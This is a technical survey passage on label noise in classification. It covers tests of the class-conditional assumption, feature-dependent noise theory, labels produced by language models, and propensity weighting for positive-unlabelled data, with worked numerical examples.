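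Some of the CIFAR-100 "errors" are arguably correct labels. Several images from the class "flatfish" show a man holding the fish, and workers tended to choose "man". The probability that a flatfish image is mislabelled therefore depends on whether it also shows a man, which clearly violates the class-conditional assumption.

### Clothing1M and the limit on predictability

A second test needs only an estimate of T and the class shares, not the true class of every case. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2021) applied it to Clothing1M, a million web images of clothing in 14 classes. The null hypothesis was that the noise is class-conditional, with the T measured on a subset with corrected labels.

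Under this hypothesis, nothing in an image helps to predict its recorded label except the true class. Even a classifier that always knew the true class could do no better than guess that class's most common recorded label. If wᵢ is the share of cases in class i, the expected rate of disagreement with the recorded labels is therefore at least

1 − Σᵢ wᵢ maxⱼ Tᵢⱼ

For Clothing1M, this minimum is about 38%. Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network on half of the images, and it disagreed with the recorded labels on only 16.05% of the other half. The test statistic is the gap between the two rates, 0.2212. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of a gap of at least ε on m independent images is at most e^(−2mε²). For this gap and m = 500,000, the bound is below 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰. The network had evidently learned to predict many of the wrong labels from the images.

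This bound treats T as known exactly, although it is an estimate. Sampling error is not a serious concern, since even a few thousand corrected labels would fix the average error rate to within about two points. But the corrected subset might have had more errors than the rest of the collection. Near-copies are another possible problem, because the network can memorise a product photo's wrong label in one half and repeat it on a copy with the same wrong label in the other, even if errors don't depend on features. But more than half of the mislabelled images would need such a copy to close the gap.

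A failure to reject would have meant little, because the test misses even large differences in error rates. In the example of dogs and wolves, "dog" is still the most common label for both breeds, so a classifier that uses the breed would predict "dog" every time and disagree with the labels on 17% of dogs, which is the minimum under class-conditional noise. The test can reject only if the most common recorded label differs between groups within the same true class. If the estimate of T is sound, Clothing1M therefore violates the assumption badly enough that the most common label varies within a class.

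### What anchor cases can test

Without corrected labels, a test has to rely on cases with a known true probability η. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses anchor cases that are equally likely to belong to either class. Under class-conditional noise, the noisy probability of such a case is the shifted threshold described earlier, which stays at 1/2 only if the two rates are equal. The test fits a logistic regression to the recorded labels and rejects equal rates if the predicted probability at the anchor is too many standard errors from 1/2. If ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1, the prediction should be near 0.4, and a standard error of 0.04 would be small enough to reject equal rates.

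Poyiadzi and colleagues call noise "class-conditional" only when the two classes have unequal error rates, so their test compares symmetric with asymmetric noise. Despite the paper's title, it does not check whether errors depend on features. Suppose annotators mislabel 30% of borderline cases in both classes but make no mistakes on clear ones. The noise depends strongly on the features, yet the noisy probability at the anchors is exactly 1/2. The test may therefore fail to reject because the labels are perfect, the noise is symmetric, the noise depends on features in this way, or there is too little data.

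A rejection can also be false if the logistic model has the wrong shape. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (Yang, Poyiadzi and colleagues, 2023) shows this with two classes arranged in four clouds of points that no straight line could separate. When the arrangement was lopsided, the original test rejected clean labels more often as the sample grew. The paper's replacement test fits a separate curve around each anchor, giving nearby cases more weight, and it avoided this problem on the same data.

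The choice of anchors matters just as much. Yang and colleagues tried their test on data from a two-storey house, where a technician wore sensors and recorded their location while walking from room to room. The researchers used radio signal strength to identify the floor, with readings from the stairs as anchors. They expected no label errors. The test did not reject equal error rates when they left the stair readings out of the training data, but it did when they included those readings labelled as one floor. Readings from the top and bottom of a staircase can also differ a lot, so assuming that each is equally likely to belong to either floor is a guess.

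Testing whether the error rate depends on features requires anchors that certainly belong to the same class but have different features. Suppose an expert can identify animals of both breeds that are certainly dogs. If cases like one breed are labelled "dog" much more often than cases like the other, the error rate is not constant. This test again compares cases within a true class, but it relies on the expert's certainty instead of an audit.

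### Human errors against synthetic ones

Wei and colleagues also trained networks on the human labels and on synthetic labels with the same T. If human errors were class-conditional, the two sets of results should differ only by chance. The table gives the percentage of clean test images that each method classified correctly.

| Method | CIFAR-10, one worker: human | Synthetic | CIFAR-10, "worst": human | Synthetic | CIFAR-100: human | Synthetic |
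|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.0 | 91.0 | 77.7 | 86.7 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| Forward correction | 86.9 | 91.7 | 79.8 | 86.9 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Co-teaching | 90.3 | 91.0 | 83.8 | 85.7 | 60.4 | 59.6 |
| ELR | 91.5 | 90.7 | 83.6 | 81.9 | 58.9 | 60.0 |
| DivideMix | 95.2 | 95.6 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

Co-teaching trains two networks, each of which selects low-loss examples for the other to train on, assuming that those examples are probably labelled correctly. ELR keeps a network's predictions close to its earlier ones. DivideMix also separates examples by loss, then replaces the doubtful labels with the networks' predictions.

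On CIFAR-10, ordinary cross-entropy training does 6 to 9 points worse with human errors than with synthetic ones. This is better evidence against the class-conditional assumption than the tiny p-value, because it shows that the violation affects the classifier. Human errors tend to fall on misleading images, so a network can learn them as a real pattern. Wei and colleagues found that networks memorised wrong human labels more readily than wrong synthetic ones.

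On CIFAR-100, the gap is about a point or less for all five methods, and two of them do slightly better with human labels. Any feature dependence there seems to make little difference to these networks beyond what T captures.

With one worker's labels, forward correction improves on cross-entropy by 1.9 points for human errors and 0.7 for synthetic ones, although its reliance on the class-conditional assumption might suggest that it would help mainly with synthetic noise. Most of these images are clear, and the correction matters mainly for ambiguous ones.

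### Benchmarks with built-in feature dependence

Several newer benchmarks generate feature-dependent noise, meaning errors that depend on the image. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* uses a trained classifier to choose plausible wrong labels. On PathMNIST, a set of bowel-cancer tissue images in nine classes, the type of noise hardly matters at a 20% error rate. At 50%, ordinary training reaches 93.8% accuracy with symmetric noise but 76.6% with feature-dependent noise, while DivideMix falls only from 95.3% to 92.3%. These are the highest accuracies reached during training. By the end, ordinary training has dropped to 52% with symmetric noise and 57% with feature-dependent noise, because a network that trains long enough memorises either kind.

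The comparison matches the overall error rate but not the rest of T. Symmetric noise spreads errors over eight wrong classes, while the generator concentrates them on lookalike classes. That concentration would do more damage even if the errors were class-conditional. The benchmark also reports large losses of accuracy on data with real clinical errors, including eye photographs that community health workers graded and experts regraded. But those data sets have very uneven class sizes, so feature dependence may not be the main cause.

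*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* generates labels by running a group of classifiers on degraded images. It measures feature dependence as the average squared distance between an image's label probabilities and the average for its class. This distance is zero under class-conditional noise and positive in all 45 CIFAR-10 settings. A positive value alone is weak evidence, because any difference in label probabilities between two images of the same class produces one.

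The training results are more informative, because they show that two kinds of feature-dependent noise can have very different effects. The benchmark compares labels from deliberately imperfect classifiers that saw clean images with labels from classifiers that saw images covered in random speckle. Just under half of the labels are wrong in each set. In both cases, the new network trains on clean images:

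| Method | Imperfect classifiers, clean images | Classifiers, speckled images |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 63.3 | 60.6 |
| Co-teaching | 65.8 | 44.9 |
| DivideMix | 57.8 | 45.8 |

The speckle led the classifiers to label many different things "frog", and only 24% of the images with that label showed one. Such consistent errors are easy to learn, so their loss is low, and methods that treat low-loss examples as correctly labelled keep them. This failure may be less common with human annotators. Mild fog, frost and changes in brightness produced label distributions closest to the human votes in CIFAR-10H, while severe degradation produced less human-like ones.

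### Labels written by language models

Language models now do much of the labelling that paid workers used to do. In *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, label items in ten networks of linked documents, products and web pages. GPT-4o-mini put the book *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under "Middle East" instead of "World", for example. Kim and colleagues trained graph neural networks, which classify an item using its own features and those of the items linked to it. They compared GPT-4o-mini's errors with synthetic errors at the same overall rate.

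On History, a network of books in 12 categories, GPT-4o-mini mislabelled 32% of items. One type of graph neural network reached 83.2% accuracy with clean labels, 82.4% with uniform errors, 78.8% when errors went to the next class in a fixed order (next-class flips), and 66.5% with the language model's errors. Next-class flips were more harmful than the language model's errors on two other networks. On Cora-ML, a network of research papers, accuracy was 66.5% with next-class flips and 70.3% with the language model's errors. On a network of children's books, where 57.5% of labels were wrong, the figures were 12.0% and 39.2%. That error rate is above 50%, so under next-class flips an item's most likely label is the wrong one.

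When Kim and colleagues generated ten sets of labels for Cora-ML, uniform noise affected different items each time, while GPT-4o-mini repeatedly mislabelled the same ones. This suggests that the model's errors depend on the items' features, but some of the pattern could also arise if the model is less accurate on certain classes. Wei and colleagues generated synthetic errors from human workers' own T, but Kim and colleagues did not do this for GPT-4o-mini, so their accuracy figures cannot separate the two explanations either.

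*Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it compares clusters of similar items within a class. Its method estimates a separate transition matrix for each cluster. When GPT-5.4-mini replaced GPT-3.5-turbo as annotator, its errors were still uneven across clusters of the same class on two networks, CiteSeer and WikiCS, and the method helped most there. On two others, DBLP and PubMed, the newer model's labels were close to clean. A better annotator can therefore make the class-conditional assumption matter less by making fewer errors, even if the remaining errors still violate it.

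The error pattern also depends on the prompt given to the LLM. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) studies labels that mark names and other terms in text. On one collection of news text, the mix of missed names and names given the wrong type varied greatly between prompts. On a data set with only two types of term, most errors were omissions whatever the prompt. A transition matrix measured with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another, even on the same texts.

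*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates errors caused by ambiguity in the task from random errors by the model. Random errors could be class-conditional if they were equally likely on every text in a class. Errors from ambiguity are unlikely to be class-conditional, because some texts are more ambiguous than others.

### Why the model is still useful

Assuming class-conditional noise can improve a classifier even when the assumption is wrong. Forward correction beat ordinary training by 0.5 to 2.1 points on five of Wei and colleagues' six sets of human labels, and did 0.3 points worse on the other. These are averages, so the correction could still have made results worse for some groups of images.

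A more realistic model has many more quantities to estimate. With K classes, T has K(K − 1) free entries, which is 2 for two classes, 90 for ten and 9,900 for a hundred. Giving each CIFAR-100 class five clusters with their own error rates would require estimating 49,500 numbers, almost as many as there are training images. A separate matrix T(x) for every image cannot realistically be estimated, even when the true classes are known. CIFAR-10 has only three human labels per image, so Wei and colleagues had to assume that similar images share the same error rates. Yang and colleagues add that T(x) is especially hard to estimate when the noise rate is high.

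With little data, the simpler model can give better estimates even for groups it doesn't distinguish. Suppose an audit covers 70 Labradors and 30 huskies, and the true mislabelling rates are 15% for Labradors and 21% for huskies. An estimate of the husky rate from the 30 huskies alone is typically off by about 7 points, while the average for all dogs is typically off by less than 6. If the true rates are instead 5% and 45%, the average for all dogs is about 28 points too low for huskies, and the estimate from the huskies alone is typically off by 9.

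## When noise depends on features: what breaks and what does not

Annotators and language models make more mistakes on some members of a class than on others, so the noise rates become functions of the features, ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x). Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, worked out which results for class-conditional noise survive this change. The noisy probability keeps its familiar form:

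η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₊(x) − ρ₋(x))η(x) + ρ₋(x)

Under class-conditional noise, the same linear function maps η to η̃ at every x. If the noise also depends on the features, the slope and intercept of that function vary with x. Menon and colleagues assume that the two noise rates sum to less than 1 at every x, which makes the slope positive everywhere.

Putting η(x) = 1/2 into the formula gives the correct threshold on η̃:

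(1 − ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x))/2

For plain accuracy, with a model flexible enough to learn η̃, feature-dependent noise does harm only when the gap between the two noise rates varies with x. Suppose the rates are 0.3 and 0.1 for younger patients but 0.45 and 0.25 for older ones. The gap is 0.2 in both groups, so the threshold is 0.4 for both, and a single threshold gives the right decision for everyone even though the noise is not class-conditional.

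The gap may well vary between hospitals in Madrid, where 70.8% of diabetes admissions carried the code in the largest hospitals and 87.0% in the small and specialised ones. If that difference is real and ρ₋ is 0.015 everywhere, the correct thresholds are 0.36 for the largest hospitals and 0.44 for the small and specialised ones. A single threshold based on the network's average rates would be 0.40, and the classifier would predict diabetes when its probability is above 56% in the largest hospitals and above 45% in the small and specialised ones.

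### Decisions that survive and decisions that flip

Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of having a disease, so the right prediction is "positive". If labellers mislabel 40% of such patients in each class, the probability of a positive label is η̃ = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.52. This is only just above one half, but that is enough to keep the prediction "positive".

Now suppose that labellers miss 30% of the positives among such patients and never mark a negative as positive. Only 18% of the labels are wrong, but η̃ = 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. A classifier that treats the labels as clean predicts "negative", although η̃ is above the correct threshold of 0.35.

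Equal rates stop being harmless when the user wants a threshold other than 1/2. Menon and colleagues show that the threshold formula for unequal costs still holds when the rates depend on x. For a target threshold t on η and equal rates f(x), it gives a threshold on η̃ of

t + (1 − 2t)f(x)

so f(x) drops out only at t = 1/2. If a doctor wants to treat everyone with at least a 20% chance of disease, the threshold on η̃ is 0.38 for patients with f(x) = 0.3 and 0.26 for patients with f(x) = 0.1. Two patients with η̃ = 0.34 can therefore need opposite decisions, because the true chance of disease is 10% for one and 30% for the other. The doctor has to know the noise rate for each patient.

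Balanced error has the same problem. Under class-conditional noise, the right threshold on η̃ was the share of positive labels, so the noise rates weren't needed. But here, if 20% of cases are positive, the best threshold on η is again 0.2, and no single threshold on η̃ can match both 0.26 and 0.38.

### Equal rates, and a weight that is not a propensity

Menon and colleagues use "instance-dependent noise" only for noise with equal rates at each x, while most later papers use it for all feature-dependent noise. Their best-known result can therefore sound broader than it is. It concerns *consistency*, which means that a method's error rate approaches the lowest possible one as the data grow. They prove that, with equal rates below 1/2, any method that is consistent on the noisy labels is also consistent on the clean ones. The reason is that

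η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2f(x))(η(x) − 1/2)

Noise moves each probability towards 1/2 but not past it. The classifier's excess error on clean data is at most 1/(1 − 2f_max) times its excess error on noisy data, where f_max is the highest noise rate. If f_max is 0.4 and the classifier disagrees with the noisy labels one percentage point more often than the best possible classifier does, its error rate on clean data is at most five points above the Bayes error. The gap reaches five points only if all the extra disagreements fall on the cases with the highest noise rate.

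This guarantee requires a flexible model. For constant-sum losses, such as the 0–1 loss, Menon and colleagues show that the clean risk equals a weighted noisy risk minus a constant, where each case has the weight

1/(1 − 2f(x))

If a model is flexible enough to fit the best prediction at each x separately, multiplying all the losses at that x by a positive weight does not change that prediction. In a restricted model, improving the predictions for some cases can worsen them for others, so the weights can change which predictions minimize the total loss.

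Suppose a simple model must make the same prediction for two groups of 100 patients. In group A, η = 0.9 and labellers make mistakes on 40% of patients in each class. In group B, η = 0.3 and the labels are perfect. The groups contain 120 positives and 80 negatives in total, so "positive" is the better prediction. But only 58 patients in group A and 30 in group B have positive labels, 88 out of 200 in total, so a model trained on these labels predicts "negative". The weights are 5 for group A and 1 for group B. The weighted counts are 58 × 5 + 30 = 320 positive labels and 42 × 5 + 70 = 280 negative ones, so the model now correctly predicts "positive".

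The weight corrects for the noise, which shrinks the apparent difference between the classes. The formula looks like an inverse propensity weight, but 1 − 2f(x) is not the probability of observing anything. All 200 patients have labels, so there are no missing patients for the others to represent. We also can't replace the weight with one over the probability that a label is correct, which is 1/0.6 = 1.67 for group A. That would give about 127 positive labels against 140 negative ones, and the prediction would again be wrong.

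Without the weights, a restricted model has a weaker guarantee, which Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry proved in 2015. If the best available classifier has a 5% error rate and the highest flip rate, f_max, is 0.4, the classifier that minimises the 0–1 loss on noisy labels has an error rate of at most 5%/(1 − 2 × 0.4) = 25%. More data does not tighten this bound, but the noise does no harm if some available classifier makes no errors.

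### When the ranking survives

Equal noise rates across classes preserve decisions at the 1/2 threshold but can change the order of the cases. Suppose one hospital mislabels 5% of patients in each class and another mislabels 35%. A patient at the first hospital with η = 0.65 has η̃ = 0.635, while a patient at the second with η = 0.8 has η̃ = 0.59. Both noisy probabilities are on the correct side of 1/2, but a clinic that tests patients in descending order of η̃ would test the patient with the lower η first.

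Ranking by η̃ can differ from ranking by η even if the noise depends only on η. In an example from Menon and colleagues, both flip rates equal η(x)/2, so η̃ = η(3/2 − η), which rises until η = 0.75 and then falls. A patient with a 95% chance of disease has η̃ = 0.52, just below the 0.54 of a patient with a 60% chance.

Menon and colleagues prove that η̃ preserves the order of η if three conditions hold:

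- Both rates depend on x only through a score that puts cases in the same order as η.
- As the score rises, neither rate falls before η reaches 1/2, and neither rises after that.
- The gap ρ₊(x) − ρ₋(x) never increases as the score rises.

Under the second condition, errors are most common near the boundary between the classes, which is plausible when people mislabel cases because the classes are hard to tell apart. The third condition holds when the two error rates are equal or constant. Without it, noise can change how cases are ranked. Suppose labellers never miss a positive, but wrongly mark 40% of negatives as positive whenever η is at most 1/2. A case with η = 0.45 then has η̃ = 0.67 and outranks a case with η = 0.6, which is always labelled correctly. If labellers instead missed 40% of positives whenever η is at most 1/2 and made no other mistakes, the ranking would stay the same.

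When all three conditions hold, a classifier with near-optimal AUC on noisy labels also has near-optimal AUC on clean ones. Menon and colleagues tested a method for this setting, the Isotron, which does not require the noise rates. It alternates between fitting a weighted sum of the features and fitting a rising curve from that sum to η̃. On handwritten sixes and sevens, with errors concentrated near the boundary and 39% of labels wrong, it classified 87.7% of clean test images correctly, against 82.6% for a regularised linear regression. On zeros and nines with 12% of labels wrong, the regression did better, with 98.5% against 97.0%. The conditions were favourable, since the experiments used only images that a line could separate with a margin.

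### How much can ignoring the noise cost?

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*, drop the requirement that the two rates be equal. They measure how much evidence about the best prediction remains at each x. With two classes, their *relative signal strength* is

M(x) = (η̃(x) − 1/2) / (η(x) − 1/2)

or zero if this ratio is negative. With equal rates, it is 1 − 2f(x), the reciprocal of Menon and colleagues' weight. It is zero for the patient with η = 0.6 and η̃ = 0.42, because the best prediction of the label is the wrong class.

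With more classes, the calculation divides the most likely noisy label's lead over each other label by the corresponding lead in the true probabilities, and takes the smallest ratio. If a picture certainly belongs to class 2 and receives labels 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, its signal strength is (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0) = 0.3.

Suppose that the signal strength is above some level κ for all but a share ε of cases. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for every learning method, some problem of this kind gives an expected excess error of at least

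(1 − 1/K)ε + c/(κ√n)

where K is the number of classes, n is the number of noisy labels and c is a positive constant that doesn't depend on n. The second term shrinks as labels accumulate, but the first does not. To prove this, they construct a problem in which every case in the weak region receives label 1, whatever its true class. The labels there say nothing about the truth, so a method can only guess, and a guess among K classes is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. With two classes and ε = 10%, noisy labels alone cannot rule out five extra percentage points of error.

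Choosing the classifier that disagrees least often with the noisy labels does almost as well as this limit allows. If the model can represent the Bayes classifier for the noisy labels, the expected excess error is at most ε plus a term that also shrinks at roughly the rate 1/(κ√n). Ignoring the noise is therefore nearly optimal in the worst case when nothing else is known about it, but this result gives no reason to discard information about the noise rates.

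Zhu and colleagues also identify which noise leaves every best prediction unchanged. If x always determines the true class, the correct label only has to be the most common one for each class at every x. The dog and wolf labels meet this condition, since annotators call 95% of Labradors and 55% of huskies "dog", so violating the class-conditional assumption would not change the best predictions for those pictures. If the class probabilities at x can take any values, the noise has to be symmetric at every x, though its rate may vary with x. Earlier work showed that symmetric noise is sufficient, and Zhu and colleagues proved that it is also necessary.

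To see how large ε might be in practice, they used the "worst" human labels for CIFAR-10, about 40% of which are wrong. They estimated η and η̃ by training one linear classifier on clean labels and another on the human ones, both using features from DINOv2, an image model trained on unlabeled images. They estimated that at most 4% of test images had no signal. This estimate depends on how well the two classifiers capture the probabilities, but it is consistent with the 95.7% accuracy of the classifier trained on the "worst" labels. Classifiers trained on the less noisy human labels reached about 98.7%.

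On CIFAR-100, the same approach reached 83.2% with human labels, while the best specialised method in the comparison reached 73.8%. Much of that gain probably comes from DINOv2's features rather than from ignoring the noise. Ignoring the noise works less well when a large network learns its features from the noisy labels, because the network can memorise the errors.

### Noisy labels fit any true probability

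Under class-conditional noise, the unknown part of the errors was just two numbers, and a few cases with a certain class could reveal them. With feature-dependent noise, there are two unknown rates at every x. Take any noisy probabilities η̃(x) strictly between 0 and 1, and choose any function η(x) strictly between 0 and 1 as the supposed truth. The following rates make the two agree:

- Where η(x) ≥ η̃(x), set ρ₋(x) = 0 and ρ₊(x) = 1 − η̃(x)/η(x).
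- Where η(x) < η̃(x), set ρ₊(x) = 0 and ρ₋(x) = (η̃(x) − η(x))/(1 − η(x)).

For example, if 42% of patients with certain features have a positive label, all of these explanations fit:

| Supposed η(x) | ρ₊(x) | ρ₋(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.275 |
| 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |

Since we can choose a different explanation at every x, neither η nor the rates are identifiable, however many records there are. Requiring the rates to sum to less than 1 doesn't help, because they always do in this construction. Zhu and colleagues give a shorter construction that works if the rates may sum to exactly 1. Each case receives a positive label with probability η̃(x) whatever its true class, so the labels carry no information about the true class beyond what the features provide.

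If we assume equal error rates, we can recover the decision at a threshold of 1/2 but not the probability. If η̃ = 0.58, the true probability could be 0.58 with perfect labels or 0.9 with a 40% error rate. Both are above 1/2, but they would mean very different things to a patient.

### What can separate errors from true uncertainty

The most direct way to estimate the noise rates is again to audit a sample, but the sample must now be large enough to show how the rates vary with x. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* describes a method for two classes. One model estimates ρ₊(x) from the audited positives, another estimates ρ₋(x) from the audited negatives, and a third estimates η̃(x) from the large noisy data set. These three estimates are combined to estimate the correct threshold at each x.

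Because all three estimates contain errors, the method leaves a safety margin around this threshold. Suppose the estimated rates are 0.3 and 0.1, each within 0.06 of the truth, and the estimate of η̃ is within 0.02. The threshold is 0.4, and the combined error is at most (0.06 + 0.06)/2 + 0.02 = 0.08. The method can safely relabel a case as positive if its estimated η̃ is above 0.48, or negative if it is below 0.32. For the cases in between, either experts supply new labels or the method draws labels at random from the estimated η(x), redrawing them in each round of training.

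In practice nobody knows the largest estimation error, so the method sets the margin by cross-validation on the audited cases. A margin set this way no longer guarantees that every relabelling is right. The audited sample must also cover the same kinds of cases as the noisy data, because a model of ρ₊(x) has no training data where there are no audited positives.

Several labels for each case can replace the audit under some conditions. *InstanT* (2023) gives a theorem that three noisy labels per case are necessary and sufficient to identify T(x), provided that T(x) is invertible. For two classes, this is because each x has three unknowns, η, ρ₊ and ρ₋. If two labellers have the same error rates and make mistakes independently, the shares of cases with zero, one and two positive labels provide only two independent numbers, because they sum to 1. A third label provides one more. *Towards the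 Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) instead requires 2K − 1 labels for K classes, which is also three for two classes but 19 for ten. The larger number comes from a general result on mixtures that does not require T(x) to be invertible.

Neither count helps when the features determine the true class. Suppose 55% of annotators call the animal in a picture a dog. It could be a husky that 55% labeled correctly, or a wolf that 55% mistook for a dog. More annotators would make the 55% estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is right. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) resolves this by assuming that human coders are more likely to be right than wrong. It also calls for clear coding rules, since the assumption fails if the rules lead most coders to the same mistake.

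Other methods restrict how T(x) can vary. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that similar cases have similar transition matrices, because people tend to make the same mistake on pictures that look alike. This assumption makes T(x) easier to estimate, but is not enough to identify it. If the labels were perfect, T(x) would be the identity matrix everywhere, which satisfies the assumption and is consistent with any η̃.

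*MIND* (2026) treats the errors of labelling models as a mixture of a few hidden "error modes", each with its own transition matrix. It proves that these matrices are identifiable if the correct label is the most likely one for each class and the data contain "anchor subspaces", which do for each mode what anchor points do for class-conditional noise. A neural network learns these subspaces along with the rest of the model, but the noisy labels cannot be used to confirm that they are real anchor subspaces. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) instead assumes that some features determine the true class while others contribute to the errors. It proves that its version of T(x) is identifiable if a method can recover the error-related part.

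Labellers can also report how sure they are, an idea that *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) introduced for this problem. Suppose 42% of patients with certain features have a positive label and 58% a negative one, and labellers are certain of the positives but only 69% sure of the negatives. If their confidence is accurate, the true share of positives is 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.31 = 0.60. Overconfident labellers would bias this estimate, so someone still has to check their confidence against true labels.

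### Correcting errors in both directions

Menon and colleagues prove that, when the noise rates are known, the unbiased loss for class-conditional noise remains unbiased if ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x) replace the constant rates. Its denominator, 1 − ρ₊(x) − ρ₋(x), then varies with x. Where the two rates sum to 0.9, dividing by it multiplies the losses by 10, so a few badly labelled groups can make training unstable. Small errors in the estimated rates also have the most effect in these groups.

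Inverse propensity weighting cannot replace this correction. A weight that depends only on x leaves the proportion of positive labels at that x unchanged, so it cannot turn an η̃ of 0.42 into an η of 0.6. Weighting only the recorded positives fails because it also increases the weight of the false positives. Suppose there are 100 patients with η = 0.6, ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1. Labellers mark 42 of the 60 true positives and 4 of the 40 true negatives as positive. Each true positive had a 70% chance of a positive label, so each recorded positive gets a weight of 1/0.7 = 1.43. The 46 recorded positives then count as 66 instead of 60.

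The unbiased loss gives each recorded positive a weight of 1.5 on the positive class and each of the 54 recorded negatives a weight of −1/6, so the weights sum to 69 − 9 = 60. The negative weights remove the contribution of the false positives. Inverse propensity weights cannot do this, because one divided by a probability is never negative. If ρ₋ were zero, only 42 positives would be recorded, none of them false, and giving each a weight of 1.43 would bring the total to 60.

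## Unrecorded positives and propensity weighting

If ρ₋ is zero, every positive mark is correct and the only errors are unrecorded positives. Such data are called positive-unlabelled. *Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption* (Coudray, Keribin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of fatigue tests on car parts. A part that cracks during the test is critical, but a part that survives might have cracked in a longer test. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data*, a note from the Polish computer science institute ICS PAS, describes patients who report migraine attacks through an app but leave some out.

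The labelling propensity e(x) is the chance that a true positive with features x has a mark, so it equals 1 − ρ₊(x). With ρ₋ = 0, the noisy probability is simply

η̃(x) = e(x)η(x)

Treating every unmarked case as negative can still give the right decisions at a threshold of 1/2. For this, Coudray and colleagues cite the condition that e(x) must be at least 1/(2η(x)) wherever η(x) is 1/2 or more. A case that is certain to be positive then needs a propensity of at least 0.5, and a case with η = 0.6 needs at least 0.83. They consider this restrictive. Labellers tend to miss the unclear positives, which need the highest propensities, and in tasks such as finding fake reviews they may mark only a small fraction of positives.

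### Constant and varying propensities

In 2008, Charles Elkan and Keith Noto assumed that every positive has the same chance c of being labeled, and called such positives *selected completely at random*. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) states this assumption as whether a case is labeled being independent of its features given its class, so it is class-conditional noise with ρ₊ = 1 − c and ρ₋ = 0. The labeled cases are then a random sample of the positives, η̃ ranks cases in the same order as η, and dividing η̃ by c recovers η.

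Elkan and Noto estimated c by training a model to predict the marks and averaging its predictions over the marked cases. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) says this estimate is valid because the marked cases are representative of all positives. However, the estimate also requires η = 1 for every marked case. If c is 0.5 and half of the positives have η = 1 while the other half have η = 0.6, the predictions are 0.5 and 0.3, so the estimate is 0.4 instead of 0.5.

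Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, let the propensity, a positive's chance of being marked, be a function e(x) of its features x. Positives marked this way are called *selected at random*, and they are a biased sample of all positives. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) shows that cases with features x are e(x)/c times as common among the marked cases as among all positives, where c is now the average propensity.

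The chance of a mark may also depend on something the features don't include, such as the severity of symptoms. Then e(x) is an average over mild and severe cases with the same features. The weighted loss derived below needs only this average, but hidden causes can make the average much harder to estimate.

The two names imitate "missing completely at random" and "missing at random". In both cases, however, the labels are missing *not* at random, as Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*. Among patients with identical features, a positive lacks a label with probability 1 − e(x) and a negative always lacks one, so the probability that a label is missing depends on its true value. The labels are missing completely at random only within the positive class, and only if the propensity is constant.

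Negatives may have been identified but not recorded. Bekker and Davis mention doctors who test both ill and healthy patients but record only the positive results. The propensity is then the chance that an ill patient is tested multiplied by the chance that a positive result is recorded. If the doctors had recorded the negative results too, any labels still missing would be visibly missing, which needs a different correction.

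### The weighted loss

If e(x) = 0.2, each marked positive represents an expected five positives with the same features, and four of them are unmarked. Training on the raw labels gives those four the loss for a negative, ℓ(t, −1), where t is the classifier's score. To correct this, we count the marked case as five positives and subtract four negatives, so its loss is 5ℓ(t, +1) − 4ℓ(t, −1). In general, the losses are:

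- For a recorded positive, (1/e(x)) ℓ(t, +1) + (1 − 1/e(x)) ℓ(t, −1).
- For an unmarked case, ℓ(t, −1).

A case with features x has a mark with probability e(x)η(x), so its expected loss is

eη [(1/e) ℓ(t, +1) + (1 − 1/e) ℓ(t, −1)] + (1 − eη) ℓ(t, −1) = η ℓ(t, +1) + (1 − η) ℓ(t, −1)

The right-hand side is the expected loss with perfect labels. Bekker and colleagues proved this for varying propensities, extending earlier work that assumed a constant rate. Setting ρ₊(x) = 1 − e(x) and ρ₋ = 0 in Natarajan and colleagues' unbiased loss gives the same loss. The denominator becomes e(x), a recorded positive contributes [ℓ(t, +1) − (1 − e(x))ℓ(t, −1)]/e(x), and an unmarked case contributes ℓ(t, −1). Propensity weighting and noise correction are therefore the same method when the noise is one-sided.

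Ordinary inverse propensity weighting would use only the marked cases and weight each by 1/e(x). Negatives are never marked, so no marked case can represent them, and the classifier would learn to predict "positive" for everyone. Keeping the unmarked cases as negatives without the subtraction also fails, because each unrecorded positive would count twice, once as a positive through the weight on a marked case and once as a negative.

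The formula applies when all cases come from one sample in which some positives are labelled. Sometimes researchers instead combine a set of known positives, such as a disease register, with an unlabelled random sample of the whole population, which still contains its full share of positives. With a constant propensity and a known share α of positives, the risk is the average of ℓ(t, −1) over the random sample plus α times the average of ℓ(t, +1) − ℓ(t, −1) over the known positives. Coudray and colleagues trace this version to 2014 work by du Plessis and colleagues.

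### Two groups with unequal propensities

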